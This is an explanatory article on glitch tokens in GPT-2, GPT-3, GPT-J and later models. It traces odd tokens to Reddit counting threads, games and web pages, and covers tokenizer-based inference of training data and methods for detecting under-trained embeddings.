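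The " Leilan" interviews of late 2023 had a related problem, because each began with an introduction that linked " Leilan" to lunar goddesses, compassion and the divine feminine, and quoted a poem about her. A model that has just read a description of a character should stay fairly close to it, whatever the character's name. Watkins used GPT-4 as the interviewer, partly so that nobody could accuse a human of asking leading questions. The interviews filled more than 6,000 pages, and he thought the parts he read had enough "coherence of character" to suggest an archetype, but he also wondered whether this was pareidolia, seeing patterns that aren't there.

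Blind coding would help separate the themes from the reader's expectations. Someone would remove the names from poems about " petertodd", " Leilan" and some control tokens, shuffle them, and ask people who don't know which is which to rate the tone. Watkins reported no such test, but he published 400 unselected " petertodd" poems and the larger logs, so others could still run it on the poems he saved.

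### Sparse text or a chance position

If the contrast between the two tokens held up under blind coding, the model could have learned it from the little text it had seen about each name. Watkins suggested that heated online arguments about Bitcoin had pushed the vector of " petertodd" towards the idea of an antagonist. Most characters in Puzzle & Dragons are named after gods, which could similarly have pushed the vector of " Leilan" towards the idea of a deity. Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, might explain that token's association with Mesopotamia.

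Some independent evidence supports this. A commenter on the 2024 post ran an automatic search for prompts that would make GPT-2 continue with " petertodd". The continuations read like chat logs and emails about blockchains, so GPT-2 had apparently learned where the name occurs. None of the examples contained anything demonic. After setting aside the glitch tokens that are close to everything, Watkins found that the nearest token to " Leilan" in GPT-J was " Metatron", another Puzzle & Dragons character. The neighbours of " petertodd" in that model were innocuous, and the token did not seem to have the associations he had seen in GPT-3.

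Several commenters preferred the explanation that a rarely trained vector stays at a roughly random position and happens to lie near certain concepts. But a close match by chance is unlikely. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, like GPT-J's, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. Even the best match among 50,000 random directions would only reach about 0.07. So either some training moved the vectors, or the network's layers turned a faint resemblance into a strong theme.

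Watkins's hypothesis, which he called vague, combines both ideas. He proposed that GPT-3 had learned directions in its embedding space for a trickster and a mother goddess, and that the two tokens pointed roughly in those directions. He compared the effect to activation steering, in which researchers make a model write about weddings, for example, by adding a vector built from the word "wedding" to its internal calculations.

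The hypothesis could in principle be tested by feeding a model random vectors in place of a token to see whether they also produce consistent themes, then trying vectors built from pairs such as "antagonist" minus "protagonist". OpenAI's service accepted only text, so outsiders could not run this test on GPT-3. A commenter recommended Llama 2 70B, an open model to which anyone can add an untrained token. Neither of Watkins's two posts reports such an experiment.

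### What happened to the models

OpenAI shut down all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so people outside the company could no longer repeat the work on the original systems. Some results had already become impossible to reproduce. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta responded to the token "?????-?????-" with the same insult every time. By December, it repeated the token correctly in 97 of 100 runs. Watkins suspected that OpenAI had trained the model further, while a commenter suggested a change in hardware or software.

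Watkins also revised his view of ChatGPT's sudden recovery in February 2023. He had taken it for a patch, but in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* he thought it more likely that OpenAI had switched to a model with a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The string " petertodd" would then be split into several tokens. Before the change, ChatGPT had written what he considered almost mystical poetry about it. Afterwards it wrote bland verse praising the Bitcoin developer. This fits the idea that the strange content depended on the single token and not on the letters, although the model itself had probably changed too.

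The " Leilan" interviews gave a similar result. Soon after the shutdown, Watkins ran the same code on GPT-3.5 models, which also split text differently, and his impression was that the character "noticeably disintegrated". These models differ from GPT-3 in more than their tokenizer, so the different splitting may not be the cause.

GPT-2 and GPT-J have the old vocabulary and are still publicly available, but in January 2024 Watkins considered them too shallow to show these effects reliably. *Glitch Tokens*, an online index of posts on the subject, lists a later post by him, from December 2024, on the " petertodd" and " Leilan" duality in the two models. Even a clear result in these models would not settle what happened in GPT-3, whose embeddings he never had.

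## Tracing the strings to their sources

In *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins tried to find out where the roughly 140 strings on their list came from and how they got into the vocabulary that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J share. They did not address why the models fail on these strings. Readers of their first post did much of the research. Some recognised strings from games they played, and a few had coined one themselves.

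### Usernames, games and shop pages

" SolidGoldMagikarp" is the name of a Reddit user who took part in r/counting, a forum where people count upwards together by posting the next number as a comment. A commenter found the name in the code of a bot that updates the forum's leaderboard, next to TheNitromeFan, RandomRedditorWithNo, Smartstocks and Adinida. The most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. The user davidjl123, the probable source of the token " davidjl", has posted 163,477, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. That token was still in GPT-4's vocabulary, and GPT-4 turned it into "jndl" or "JDL".

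The forum may also explain why ChatGPT answered "182" to " TheNitromeFan" and "406" to " Smartstocks". One commenter noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated these usernames as numbers, and suggested that they had appeared among numbers in its training text.

The creator of TPPStreamerBot also wrote in. The bot watched the chat of Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that an online audience controlled together, and copied the host's messages to a live feed on Reddit.

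Ten tokens come from Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game. One commenter recognised " guiIcon" and " externalToEVA" as properties that add-ons for the game use, and "srfN" turned up in a saved game that a player posted online to demonstrate a bug. Minecraft logs contain "ForgeModLoader", "MpServer" and "UCHIJ". GPT-3 answered "ForgeModLoader" with "Hello, my name is Steve", and a reader pointed out that Minecraft's default character is named Steve. The match may be a coincidence, because GPT-3 gave the same reply to long runs of "ÃÂ", which have no known link to Minecraft.

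Another group of strings comes from Puzzle & Dragons, the mobile game with the character Leilan. "龍喚士" means "dragon caller" and appears often on the game's Japanese site, while the American site uses both "Dragonbound" and "Dragon Caller". When davinci-instruct-beta answered "龍喚士" with " Dragonbound", it was therefore mixing up two terms from the same game. "サーティワン" means "thirty-one". A player traced it to a promotion with the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, known for its 31 flavours, in which seven characters had the word in front of their names. Rumbelow and Watkins had written in their post that Leilan had no basis in traditional mythology, but a reader explained that she and her siblings represent mythological Chinese constellations, and that she is the red bird.

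The shop tokens come from code that visitors to a web page don't normally see. Rumbelow and Watkins found "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShipAvailable", "inventoryQuantity" and others together in the code of a page that seemed to sell a dress. The first looks like a field that records whether customers can buy the item both in the store and on the website.

Finding a string somewhere on the web doesn't prove that OpenAI used that page. The evidence is stronger when a dozen odd tokens appear together on one kind of page, as with the dress, than when a token like "ItemTracker" or "EngineDebug" could have come from many places.

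### How a few pages can earn a token

BPE counts every occurrence of a pair, so a page that repeats a string 10,000 times influences the vocabulary as much as 10,000 pages that each use it once.

In September 2024, Lao Mein, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *Glitch Token Catalog*, which covers the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had not identified and many of the others. For each token, it gives the number of files that contain it among the 20,610 in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data.

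About 99% of the copies of the token "@#&" are in a single file, where it appears 3,299 times in a script for a Minecraft add-on. In the other 24 files that contain it, it appears one to four times each as a censored swear word, which is how Rumbelow and Watkins had interpreted it.

The "ÃÂ" tokens are an even more extreme case. They consist of garbled characters that often appear when software misreads a text's encoding. The vocabulary has tokens for runs of these characters, each run twice as long as the last, up to 64 characters. This is the pattern we would expect from BPE, because once "ÃÂ" is a token, its most frequent neighbour in a long run is another "ÃÂ". OpenWebText has 9,468 copies of the longest token in only 26 files, all from archive.org, where a few old comments contain enormous blocks of these characters.

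A token's number indicates how common its text was in the sample OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. GPT-2's merged tokens are numbered in the order BPE created them. Since BPE always joins the most frequent pair left, a lower number means a higher count at the time of creation. The longest "ÃÂ" token is number 35,496, " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090, and " fundamentalist" is 42,277. The username was therefore at least as common in that sample as the word "fundamentalist".

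### " practition" and its neighbours

Rumbelow and Watkins expected " practition" to remain a mystery. Lao Mein took this as a challenge and explained the token in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, published on 20 September 2024, a day before the catalogue.

| Token | Number | Files that contain it (of 20,610) |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17,629 | 13 |
| " practitioners" | 24,068 | 14,646 |
| " practitioner" | 32,110 | 9,942 |
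| "ortunately" | 4,690 | 14 |
| "Fortunately" | 31,276 | 15,667 |
| " volunte" | 7,105 | 34 |
| " volunteer" | 13,904 | 20,037 |
| " TheNitrome" | 42,089 | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42,090 | 0 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 42,202 | 0 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43,453 | 0 |

The BPE fragment " practition" is rarely used, because "practitioner" and its plural have their own tokens. Lao Mein found 13 examples in all of OpenWebText, mostly misspellings, words broken by stray spaces or hyphens, and rare forms such as "practitioning".

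One of the 13 puzzled Lao Mein. The tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", although splitting it into " practitioner" and "r" would use the longer token. It does this because it applies merge rules in order, and the rule that makes "err" comes well before the rule that makes " practitioner" (8,056 against 32,110).

The tokens " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" have consecutive numbers, which means BPE created the longer one immediately after the shorter one. The longer string contains the shorter one, so it can't be more frequent. If it had been noticeably less frequent, BPE would have merged some of the thousands of other pairs with similar counts first. The two counts must therefore have been almost equal, so " TheNitrome" hardly ever occurred without "Fan" after it. "Nitrome" has a slightly lower number, 42,066, and is also the name of a game developer, so it did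 occur elsewhere.

This method needs only the vocabulary, not the model or its training data. However, it would miss " practition" because two longer tokens share that fragment's occurrences. Neither comes close to the fragment's count, so their token numbers are thousands away from its own.

The token IDs of "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" are also over a thousand apart. BPE counts the whole sample before each merge, which doesn't fit Lao Mein's guess that the tokenizer had read more of the user's posts at a later stage. A simpler explanation is that the name also appears on Reddit as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", with no space before "Solid". Both forms add to the count of "GoldMagikarp", but only the form with a space adds to the count of " SolidGoldMagikarp".

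### Removed from the training text, or absorbed?

Two main ideas could explain how a string can be common when the tokenizer is built but rare when the model is trained. Someone may have filtered the text out in between. Several readers of the first post pointed out that comments containing only a number are obvious candidates for removal. Alternatively, the text may have stayed in, but longer tokens absorbed the string, as with " practition".

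Absorption also explains the zero for " TheNitrome", but it can't explain the zero for " TheNitromeFan", which isn't part of any longer token. For the usernames, the tokenizer's sample must have included text that is missing from OpenWebText. This fits either the filtering idea or a tokenizer built on a different collection.

But OpenWebText is a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, so a string with a count of zero there may still have appeared in the original. Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't find the token "assetsadobe" anywhere online, and no OpenWebText file contains it. Yet Lao Mein reports that GPT-2 continues it nearly every time with the rest of a web address for photographs on the site of The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity. GPT-2 couldn't produce an address like that by chance, so its training data must have contained it. ("natureconservancy" is also a glitch token, with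 a number only two or three lower, so the two probably came from the same pages.) The token "cffffcc", part of a colour code from the online game World of Warcraft, also has a count of zero, but GPT-2 almost always completes the code correctly.

So the complete-removal explanation is wrong for at least some of the tokens with a count of zero. The evidence is thinner for the usernames. Lao Mein found that GPT-2 follows them with text that reads like Reddit posts, but printed only two examples for each of two names and none for an invented username for comparison. Attempts to get GPT-2 to count by prompting it with these names failed.

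Greg Maxwell, the Bitcoin developer behind " gmaxwell", wondered whether OpenAI had noticed an early model defaming him and Peter Todd and deliberately removed text that mentioned them. Both men had been harassed on Reddit. Other commenters disputed his suggestion, and nobody seems to know whether it is right. " petertodd" occurs in 29 OpenWebText files, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI filtered its own data, because the people who re-created the data would not have applied a private OpenAI filter.

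Neither idea explains the "ÃÂ" runs. OpenWebText contains thousands of copies of the longest token, so the runs were not removed or absorbed into a longer token. But they only helped to predict more "ÃÂ". Lao Mein concluded that the real cause of glitches is that a model learns to ignore a token, however often it appears, if the token carries no information about the words that follow. When a user asks the model to repeat such a token, the model has to use something it has learned to ignore.

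Some of the counts support the view that rarity isn't the only factor. " volunte" occurs in 34 files and did not behave like a glitch token in GPT-2, while " petertodd" occurs in nearly as many and is on the list. The listed token ".[" occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, largely in Wikipedia references, but Rumbelow and Watkins had called their punctuation tokens borderline cases, so it may not belong on the list at all. The number of files is also a crude measure of how much training a token received. Lao Mein judged the theory by GPT-2's output and had not yet examined the model's internals, so the theory remains a hypothesis. Models such as OLMo, whose developers have published the training text, allow a better test than a re-creation does.

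Even Lao Mein could not trace two tokens, "?????-" and "?????-?????-". The second, which davinci-instruct-beta had answered with the same insult every time, has a count of zero. The first occurs in three files, where web pages had failed to display a Hindi tweet properly, so the question marks may stand for letters that some program could not handle. The tokens' numbers, 25,658 and 31,666, are much lower than that of " SolidGoldMagikarp", so the tokenizer's sample must have contained a lot of this text. Lao Mein also found that both tokens make GPT-2 behave strangely even when they are the whole prompt, which almost no other glitch token does.

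### From odd tokens to undisclosed training data

Since known sources can explain some odd tokens, other odd tokens may offer clues about unknown sources. Companies rarely say much about their training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, which covers two models with public weights, describes the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. But the tokenizer is public, so researchers can search it for odd tokens.

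Hayase and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* that a tokenizer's merge rules are enough to estimate the mix of sources in its training data. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) explains that the ordered list of merges is useful because it records how and when each token was put together, which a plain vocabulary list doesn't.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, applied this kind of reasoning to the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5. The vocabulary has over 1,600 tokens of more than two Chinese characters. A panel of six experts judged 773 of them (46.6%) to be polluted, including 459 from online gambling and 219 from pornography. The panel's definition was broad and included phrases such as "free video", but gambling and pornography alone account for 41% of these long tokens.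 Some of the tokens look innocent, such as "青青草", which means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app.

The panel found no polluted Chinese tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues think this may indicate cleaner training data, though a vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens could also contain none. Because the vocabularies differed, they could compare models by asking them to repeat and explain both polluted and normal Chinese tokens.

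| Model | Normal, repeated | Polluted, repeated | Normal, explained | Polluted, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (old vocabulary) | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.1% | 60.3% | 81.8% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |

GPT-4-turbo receives the same strings as several smaller tokens and repeats all of them, much as GPT-2 and GPT-J could copy random strings. Models have trouble with these strings when each one is a single token.

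Zhang and colleagues illustrate how spam gets into training data with a Chinese news page from mC4, a public collection of web text. The articles are normal, but the top and bottom of the page are full of advertising, and one gambling phrase appears 67 times. The researchers suspect, though one page cannot establish it, that such phrases appear only in the first stage of training, always next to other spam.

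They also tried to estimate how much of the training data was polluted. Their starting point was Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency f is roughly inversely proportional to its rank r:

f ≈ c / r,  so  log f ≈ log c − log r

Researchers trained tokenizers on public text, where they could count how often each token appeared, and plotted each token's frequency against its ID number on logarithmic scales. The points formed a wide band, so they fitted lines along its top, middle and bottom, which let them estimate a range for a token's frequency from its ID number. For GPT-4o, they used token 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, together with three shorter tokens, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. They acknowledge that they have no true figure to check this estimate against.

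The estimate also may not hold for the model's training data, because a token's number reflects only the text used to build the tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues describe that text as commonly representative of the training data, but the two probably differed a great deal for the glitch token " TheNitromeFan". OpenAI could have removed most of the gambling spam before training GPT-4o without changing the token numbers.

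Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, got around this by questioning the models. The gpt-oss models use almost the same tokenizer as GPT-5, so Finke used their public weights to pick out about 50 unusual Chinese tokens. Finke then asked GPT-5 and related models to translate each token into English and name its language, repeating the question four times. A model can't work out a single token's meaning from its characters, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in the training data.

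Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly in all four attempts and 19 in none. The 18 include the names of a nationalist website and of what seem to be pornographic sites. Claude 4, which Finke used as a control, translated all 49. Finke took failure as a sign that a token was probably absent from the training data, but a model could also fail on a token that appeared there only a few times. Four attempts per token is also a small sample. One string appears twice in the results, and GPT-5 translated it correctly two or three times in one row and never in the other.

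Finke suspected that the phrases had come from GitHub, a code-sharing site that also hosts some spam and lists of phrases that moderators want to block. If so, GPT-5 learned some of the phrases from those blocklists. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub tended to get more correct translations (a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 would be a perfect match), but Finke notes that a phrase with many hits on GitHub may simply be common everywhere.

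## Measuring under-training in the weights

A string's source can suggest that a model rarely saw it in training, but it can't show what the model learned about it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its token vectors directly. They can work out from the arithmetic of training what the vectors of a rarely seen token should look like.

### What training does to a token that never appears

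A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position in its training text. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable. For the output vector uᵢ of token i, the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) is

(pᵢ − yᵢ) h

Here h is the model's internal state at that position, pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, and yᵢ is 1 if token i was correct and 0 otherwise. Training moves uᵢ a small step opposite to the gradient.

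When token i is the correct token, the step pulls uᵢ towards h. At every other position it pushes uᵢ away from h, with a strength proportional to pᵢ. A new model with 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 1/50,000, so at first one pull is about as strong as 50,000 pushes. A token that never appears gets only pushes, without the strong pulls that a token gets when it appears occasionally.

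The internal state h varies by position, but the states have an average direction, and the pushes add up along it. Suppose h alternates between (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and each push moves the vector by −0.01 times h. An unseen token's vector that starts at (0, 0) moves to (−0.01, −0.005) and then to (−0.02, 0). The changes to the second coordinate cancel out, while the first coordinate becomes more negative with each push. The vector therefore points away from the average state, and the token gets a negative score in both states. The pushes shrink as pᵢ approaches zero.

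Other unseen tokens get nearly the same pushes, so their output vectors drift in the same direction. Land and Bartolo's working hypothesis is that the model can use this shared direction to give all these tokens very low scores at once, by keeping a constant component in its internal state.

Input vectors behave differently if the model has a separate table for them. The gradient for a row of the input table is zero unless the token occurs in the current batch of text, so the row of an unseen token gets no corrections at all. It either keeps its random starting value or shrinks through weight decay, a common technique that multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the fraction left after n steps is

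(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the vector, and after 100,000 steps about 5% of it remains. The learning rate usually falls during training. If it fell steadily to zero, about 22% would remain.

Developers apply weight decay in different ways. GPT-NeoX and Pythia shrink only the rows in use at a given step, so the input vectors of unseen tokens keep their initial values. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, and version 1.7 shrinks every row. An unseen token's input vector can therefore end up near zero in one model and keep its original length in another.

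With tied embeddings, each token has one vector that serves as both its input and output embedding. Training still updates an unseen token's vector through its output role, and if a user types the token, the network receives that same vector as input. The vector mostly encodes that the token is an unlikely output, which does little to distinguish it from other unlikely outputs.

### Land and Bartolo's method

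Land and Bartolo used these predictions to search for under-trained tokens. They first set aside tokens that their prompts couldn't test. These include pieces of characters and "unreachable" tokens, which the tokenizer never produces from text. To find the unreachable ones, they converted each token to text and back and checked whether they got the same token.

For models with tied embeddings, they needed some tokens that were almost certainly unused. Many vocabularies contain placeholders reserved for later use, and some embedding tables have spare rows at the end. There are also byte values that never occur in UTF-8, the standard encoding of text. The mean of these tokens' output vectors serves as the reference:

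u_ref = (1/n) Σ uᵢ, summed over the n known unused tokens

They then calculated the cosine distance from each token's output vector to the reference:

distance = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

For example, if the reference vector is (1, 0) and a token's vector is (0.8, 0.6), both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so the distance is 0.2. A second token with the vector (−0.6, 0.8) would have a distance of 1.6. The first token is much more suspect because its vector is much closer to the direction of the vectors for tokens that training never used.

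For models with separate input and output tables, the main indicator is the length of a token's input vector, with shorter vectors more strongly suggesting under-training. This measure needs no reference tokens. It also distinguishes unseen tokens from those that appear only as input, such as the marker that opens a text. The model never has to predict that marker, so its output vector looks under-trained even though its input vector is well trained.

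Neither indicator has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspect 2% of tokens and tried to make the model produce each one. They wrote three prompts that would almost certainly get the model to produce the token if it were normal. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it repeating the token about twenty times. In the second, an assistant explains what strings mean and starts each answer by repeating the string. The third is the token over and over. If the token's probability stayed below 1% in all three, they counted it as confirmed as under-trained.

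This test is much stricter than asking a chatbot to repeat a string, and it also works on base models, which don't follow instructions well. Land and Bartolo confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained in most of the models they tested. They acknowledge that some tokens they did not confirm can still cause errors in ordinary use.

### Comparing the vectors with the training text

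The method assumes that suspect vectors belong to tokens the model rarely saw. This can be checked for OLMo because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI shared how often each token occurred in training. Land and Bartolo compared these counts with their indicators for OLMo v1.7 7B and found a strong correlation over ten orders of magnitude. The indicators therefore separate common tokens from very common ones, as well as rare tokens from the rest.

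They also ran the three prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens to see what the 2% cut-off had missed. The model failed on 191 of them. Of these, 175 were among the 993 most suspect tokens by input length, and the other 16 were among the remaining 48,582. A suspect token was therefore over 500 times as likely to fail as one of the rest. Most of the suspects still passed, so an unusual vector doesn't guarantee a failure this severe.

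OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks that it can no longer produce. Many of them still have trained vectors, and the training counts confirm that they appeared in the training data. The mismatch arose partly because an update to the tokenizer software changed how it split text.

The OLMo data show that an under-trained vector, a low count in the training data and a failure to produce the token usually go together. But a strong correlation over a whole vocabulary can still have a few dozen exceptions, so the data don't rule out Lao Mein's idea that a model can also learn to ignore a frequent token that carries no information.

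### Models that share a tokenizer

Rare tokens also tend to be longer and stranger than common ones, and those qualities might cause the trouble. Models that share a tokenizer but not their training text offer a kind of natural experiment, because the strings are the same in each model. The table shows how many of the most suspect 2% of tokens Land and Bartolo confirmed.

| Tokenizer | Model | Embeddings | Confirmed | Tested |
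|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | tied | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | tied | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | separate | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | separate | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | separate | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | separate | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | separate | 178 | 993 |

(The count for OLMo varies from 175 to 179 depending on which indicator picks the candidates.)

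GPT-J has about four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 Medium. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because two sizes of the same model can differ just as much. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, out of 5,117 tested in each. Command R had 306 and the larger Command R+ had 75. GPT-J also has separate embedding tables, so its candidates were selected using a different indicator.

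The comparison between Pythia and OLMo is better. They are about the same size and both have separate tables, yet OLMo has nearly 13 times as many confirmed tokens. Pythia was trained on the Pile, the same text its tokenizer was built from, while OLMo was trained on other text. The other difference is that OLMo v1.7 shrinks the input vectors of unseen tokens and Pythia doesn't, which could make the same under-training more harmful in OLMo. Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic tests of this effect in recent language models.

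" SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. GPT-2's training text was closer to the text used to build its tokenizer, and it may well have contained some of that user's Reddit posts. This fits Lao Mein's observation that GPT-2 continues some of the usernames with text that resembles a Reddit post.

All the examples that Land and Bartolo print for the two GPT-2 models, including "reportprint", " externalToEVA" and " RandomRedditor", are parts of longer tokens, such as " externalToEVAOnly" and " RandomRedditorWithNo". The examples for GPT-NeoX and Pythia, "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", are also BPE fragments. The longer tokens could have absorbed nearly all occurrences of these fragments even if nobody had removed any text. " SolidGoldMagikarp" isn't part of a longer token, so its failure in GPT-J and Phi-2 points to missing text. The printed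 examples were hand-picked, but they suggest that absorption and missing text both produce under-trained tokens, in proportions that depend on the model.

Absorption can't explain all of GPT-2's apparently untrained tokens. These also include nearly all of its ASCII control characters, among them the tab and the carriage return. Land and Bartolo suspect that the developers removed these characters from the training text but not from the text that users type.

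Single files also produced some of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. Its developers published the text used to train its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could search it for the tokens' origins. One document, which repeated a run-together piece of "lorem ipsum" filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be, produced several long under-trained tokens. A list of word-game solutions, sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect.

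*MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for several languages, made the reverse comparison by changing the tokenizer while keeping its training text the same. It used two tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the last 10% with ordinary BPE tokens, and the other with tokens that span several words. The researchers trained small Llama-style models with each and included a few dummy tokens that never occurred in the text. The average of the dummy tokens' vectors gave an exact reference for "unused". The model with ordinary BPE tokens had far more tokens close to that reference. This count describes vectors rather than failures in use, but it supports the idea that the late merges of BPE waste part of the vocabulary.

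### Predictions for closed models

The weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are secret, but their tokenizer is public, and open models such as StableLM2 use modified versions of it. Land and Bartolo therefore took tokens that had failed in the open models and tried them on OpenAI's. They put them into a list of supposed passwords in Python code and asked the model to reformat the list without changing the passwords.

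All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens, including " ForCanBeConverted" and "useRalative". Some replaced a token with something else and then failed to distinguish the two. Others produced repetitive output. GPT-4o had a new vocabulary, which contained its own under-trained tokens.

For Claude 2, Land and Bartolo had only a tokenizer Anthropic had released. They looked for long tokens inside even longer ones, such as "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum". Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently used a different tokenizer. Although these models are now several generations old, the results are still a useful test of the theory because the researchers chose the strings before they saw how the closed models would respond.

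### Near the centre or far from it

The glitch tokens first attracted attention because they lay near the centres of clusters in embedding space. Rumbelow and Watkins later measured each token's distance from the centroid of the whole vocabulary, and the results for the three models contradicted each other.

| Model | Embeddings | Glitch token | Its distance from the centroid | Mean distance of all tokens |
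|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | tied | " TheNitrome" | 1.54 | 3.39 |
| GPT2-xl | tied | " TheNitrome" | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | separate | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.06 | 1.00 |

In GPT2-small and GPT-J, the tokens closest to the centroid include many glitch tokens. In GPT2-xl, the closest tokens are very common ones such as " It", " That" and the full stop, while the glitch tokens are among the farthest.

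Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models might start training with different random values, and that most glitch tokens stay close to those values because the model rarely or never encounters them. This is plausible for GPT-J. A commenter pointed out that GPT-J, unlike the two GPT-2 models, doesn't tie its embeddings, and Land and Bartolo also list it as untied. Its input vectors for tokens it never saw got no corrections, so they should have kept their starting values or shrunk.

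Random starting values alone would not put a vector near the centre, though. If each of the 4,096 numbers in a GPT-J token's vector had started with a typical size of 0.02, a common choice, the vector would have had a length of about 1.28, which is farther out than the average trained token. To end up at 0.06, the vectors must have either started much smaller or lost most of their length to weight decay.

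The suggestion works less well for GPT-2. Because its input and output embeddings are tied, training updates even a token that never appears, through the output layer at every step, so the token's vector moves from its starting point. The distances Rumbelow and Watkins list fit this. The 21 tokens closest to the centroid in GPT2-small all lie between 1.530 and 1.538 from it, and the 20 farthest in GPT2-xl all lie between 3.32 and 3.34. In each model, the neglected tokens seem to have gone through much the same process.

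Both models have tied embeddings, so tying can't explain why that process led to the centre in one and to the edge in the other. The difference may have more to do with the ordinary tokens. Most tokens are the wrong answer most of the time, so training can push the whole vocabulary in a common direction, which also moves the centroid. It would explain the observed distances if ordinary tokens drifted nearly as far as the neglected ones in GPT2-small but less far in GPT2-xl. Nobody has confirmed this. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed examining checkpoints saved during training, which would show which embeddings moved and when.

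Another commenter brought up hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed that the same glitch tokens were among the nearest neighbours of almost any token. This can happen when those tokens are near the centre. If two unrelated tokens are each at distance r from the centre, in directions at right angles to each other, the distance between them is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r. Each is only r from a token at the centre. In GPT-J, r is about 1, so " SolidGoldMagikarp" is closer to a typical token than most other tokens are.

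Hubness explains why the strings kept turning up in searches of GPT2-small and GPT-J. It doesn't explain how the strings got to the centre or why the models can't repeat them, and it explains little about distances in GPT2-xl.

It is also uncertain whether a token's distance from the centroid affects the model's behaviour. Rumbelow and Watkins had suspected that tokens near the centroid are harder to repeat. GPT2-xl, whose glitch tokens are far from the centroid, did repeat more of them than the other two models, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. In Land and Bartolo's stricter test, GPT2-xl had slightly more failures than GPT-2 Medium.

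Not all of the listed glitch tokens lie near the centre in GPT2-small. "inventoryQuantity" and "natureconservancy" are among the 20 farthest tokens, at distances of 5.23 and 5.12. GPT-2 had probably learned at least "natureconservancy", since Lao Mein found that the model could complete a web address on The Nature Conservancy's site. The list came from tests on other models, so these two tokens may not cause trouble in GPT2-small. Alternatively, a token that appeared often in one fixed context during training might get a distinctive vector but still be hard for the model to repeat elsewhere.

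Distance from the centroid is therefore a poor general test for glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo instead compare each token's vector with those of known unused tokens from the same model, wherever those vectors lie. They also tried subtracting the centroid from every vector before measuring the angles. In GPT-2 Medium this led to the same 49 confirmed tokens, and in the other models it did not consistently improve the results.

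### Searching by uncertainty

Other researchers have looked for glitch tokens without assuming what their vectors look like. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, used the model's uncertainty. They asked a model to repeat a token, supplied the start of the answer, and measured the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H = − Σ pᵥ log pᵥ, summed over the vocabulary

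Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one token. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 1.39 if four are. When asked to repeat a token it can read, a model should assign nearly all the probability to one token, so high entropy suggests the token may be under-trained.

Measuring the entropy of every token is slow. GlitchMiner starts from one token and takes its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space. It estimates their entropies from the gradient at the starting token:

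H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e_t − e_t₀)

Here e_t is the embedding of token t. The program tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

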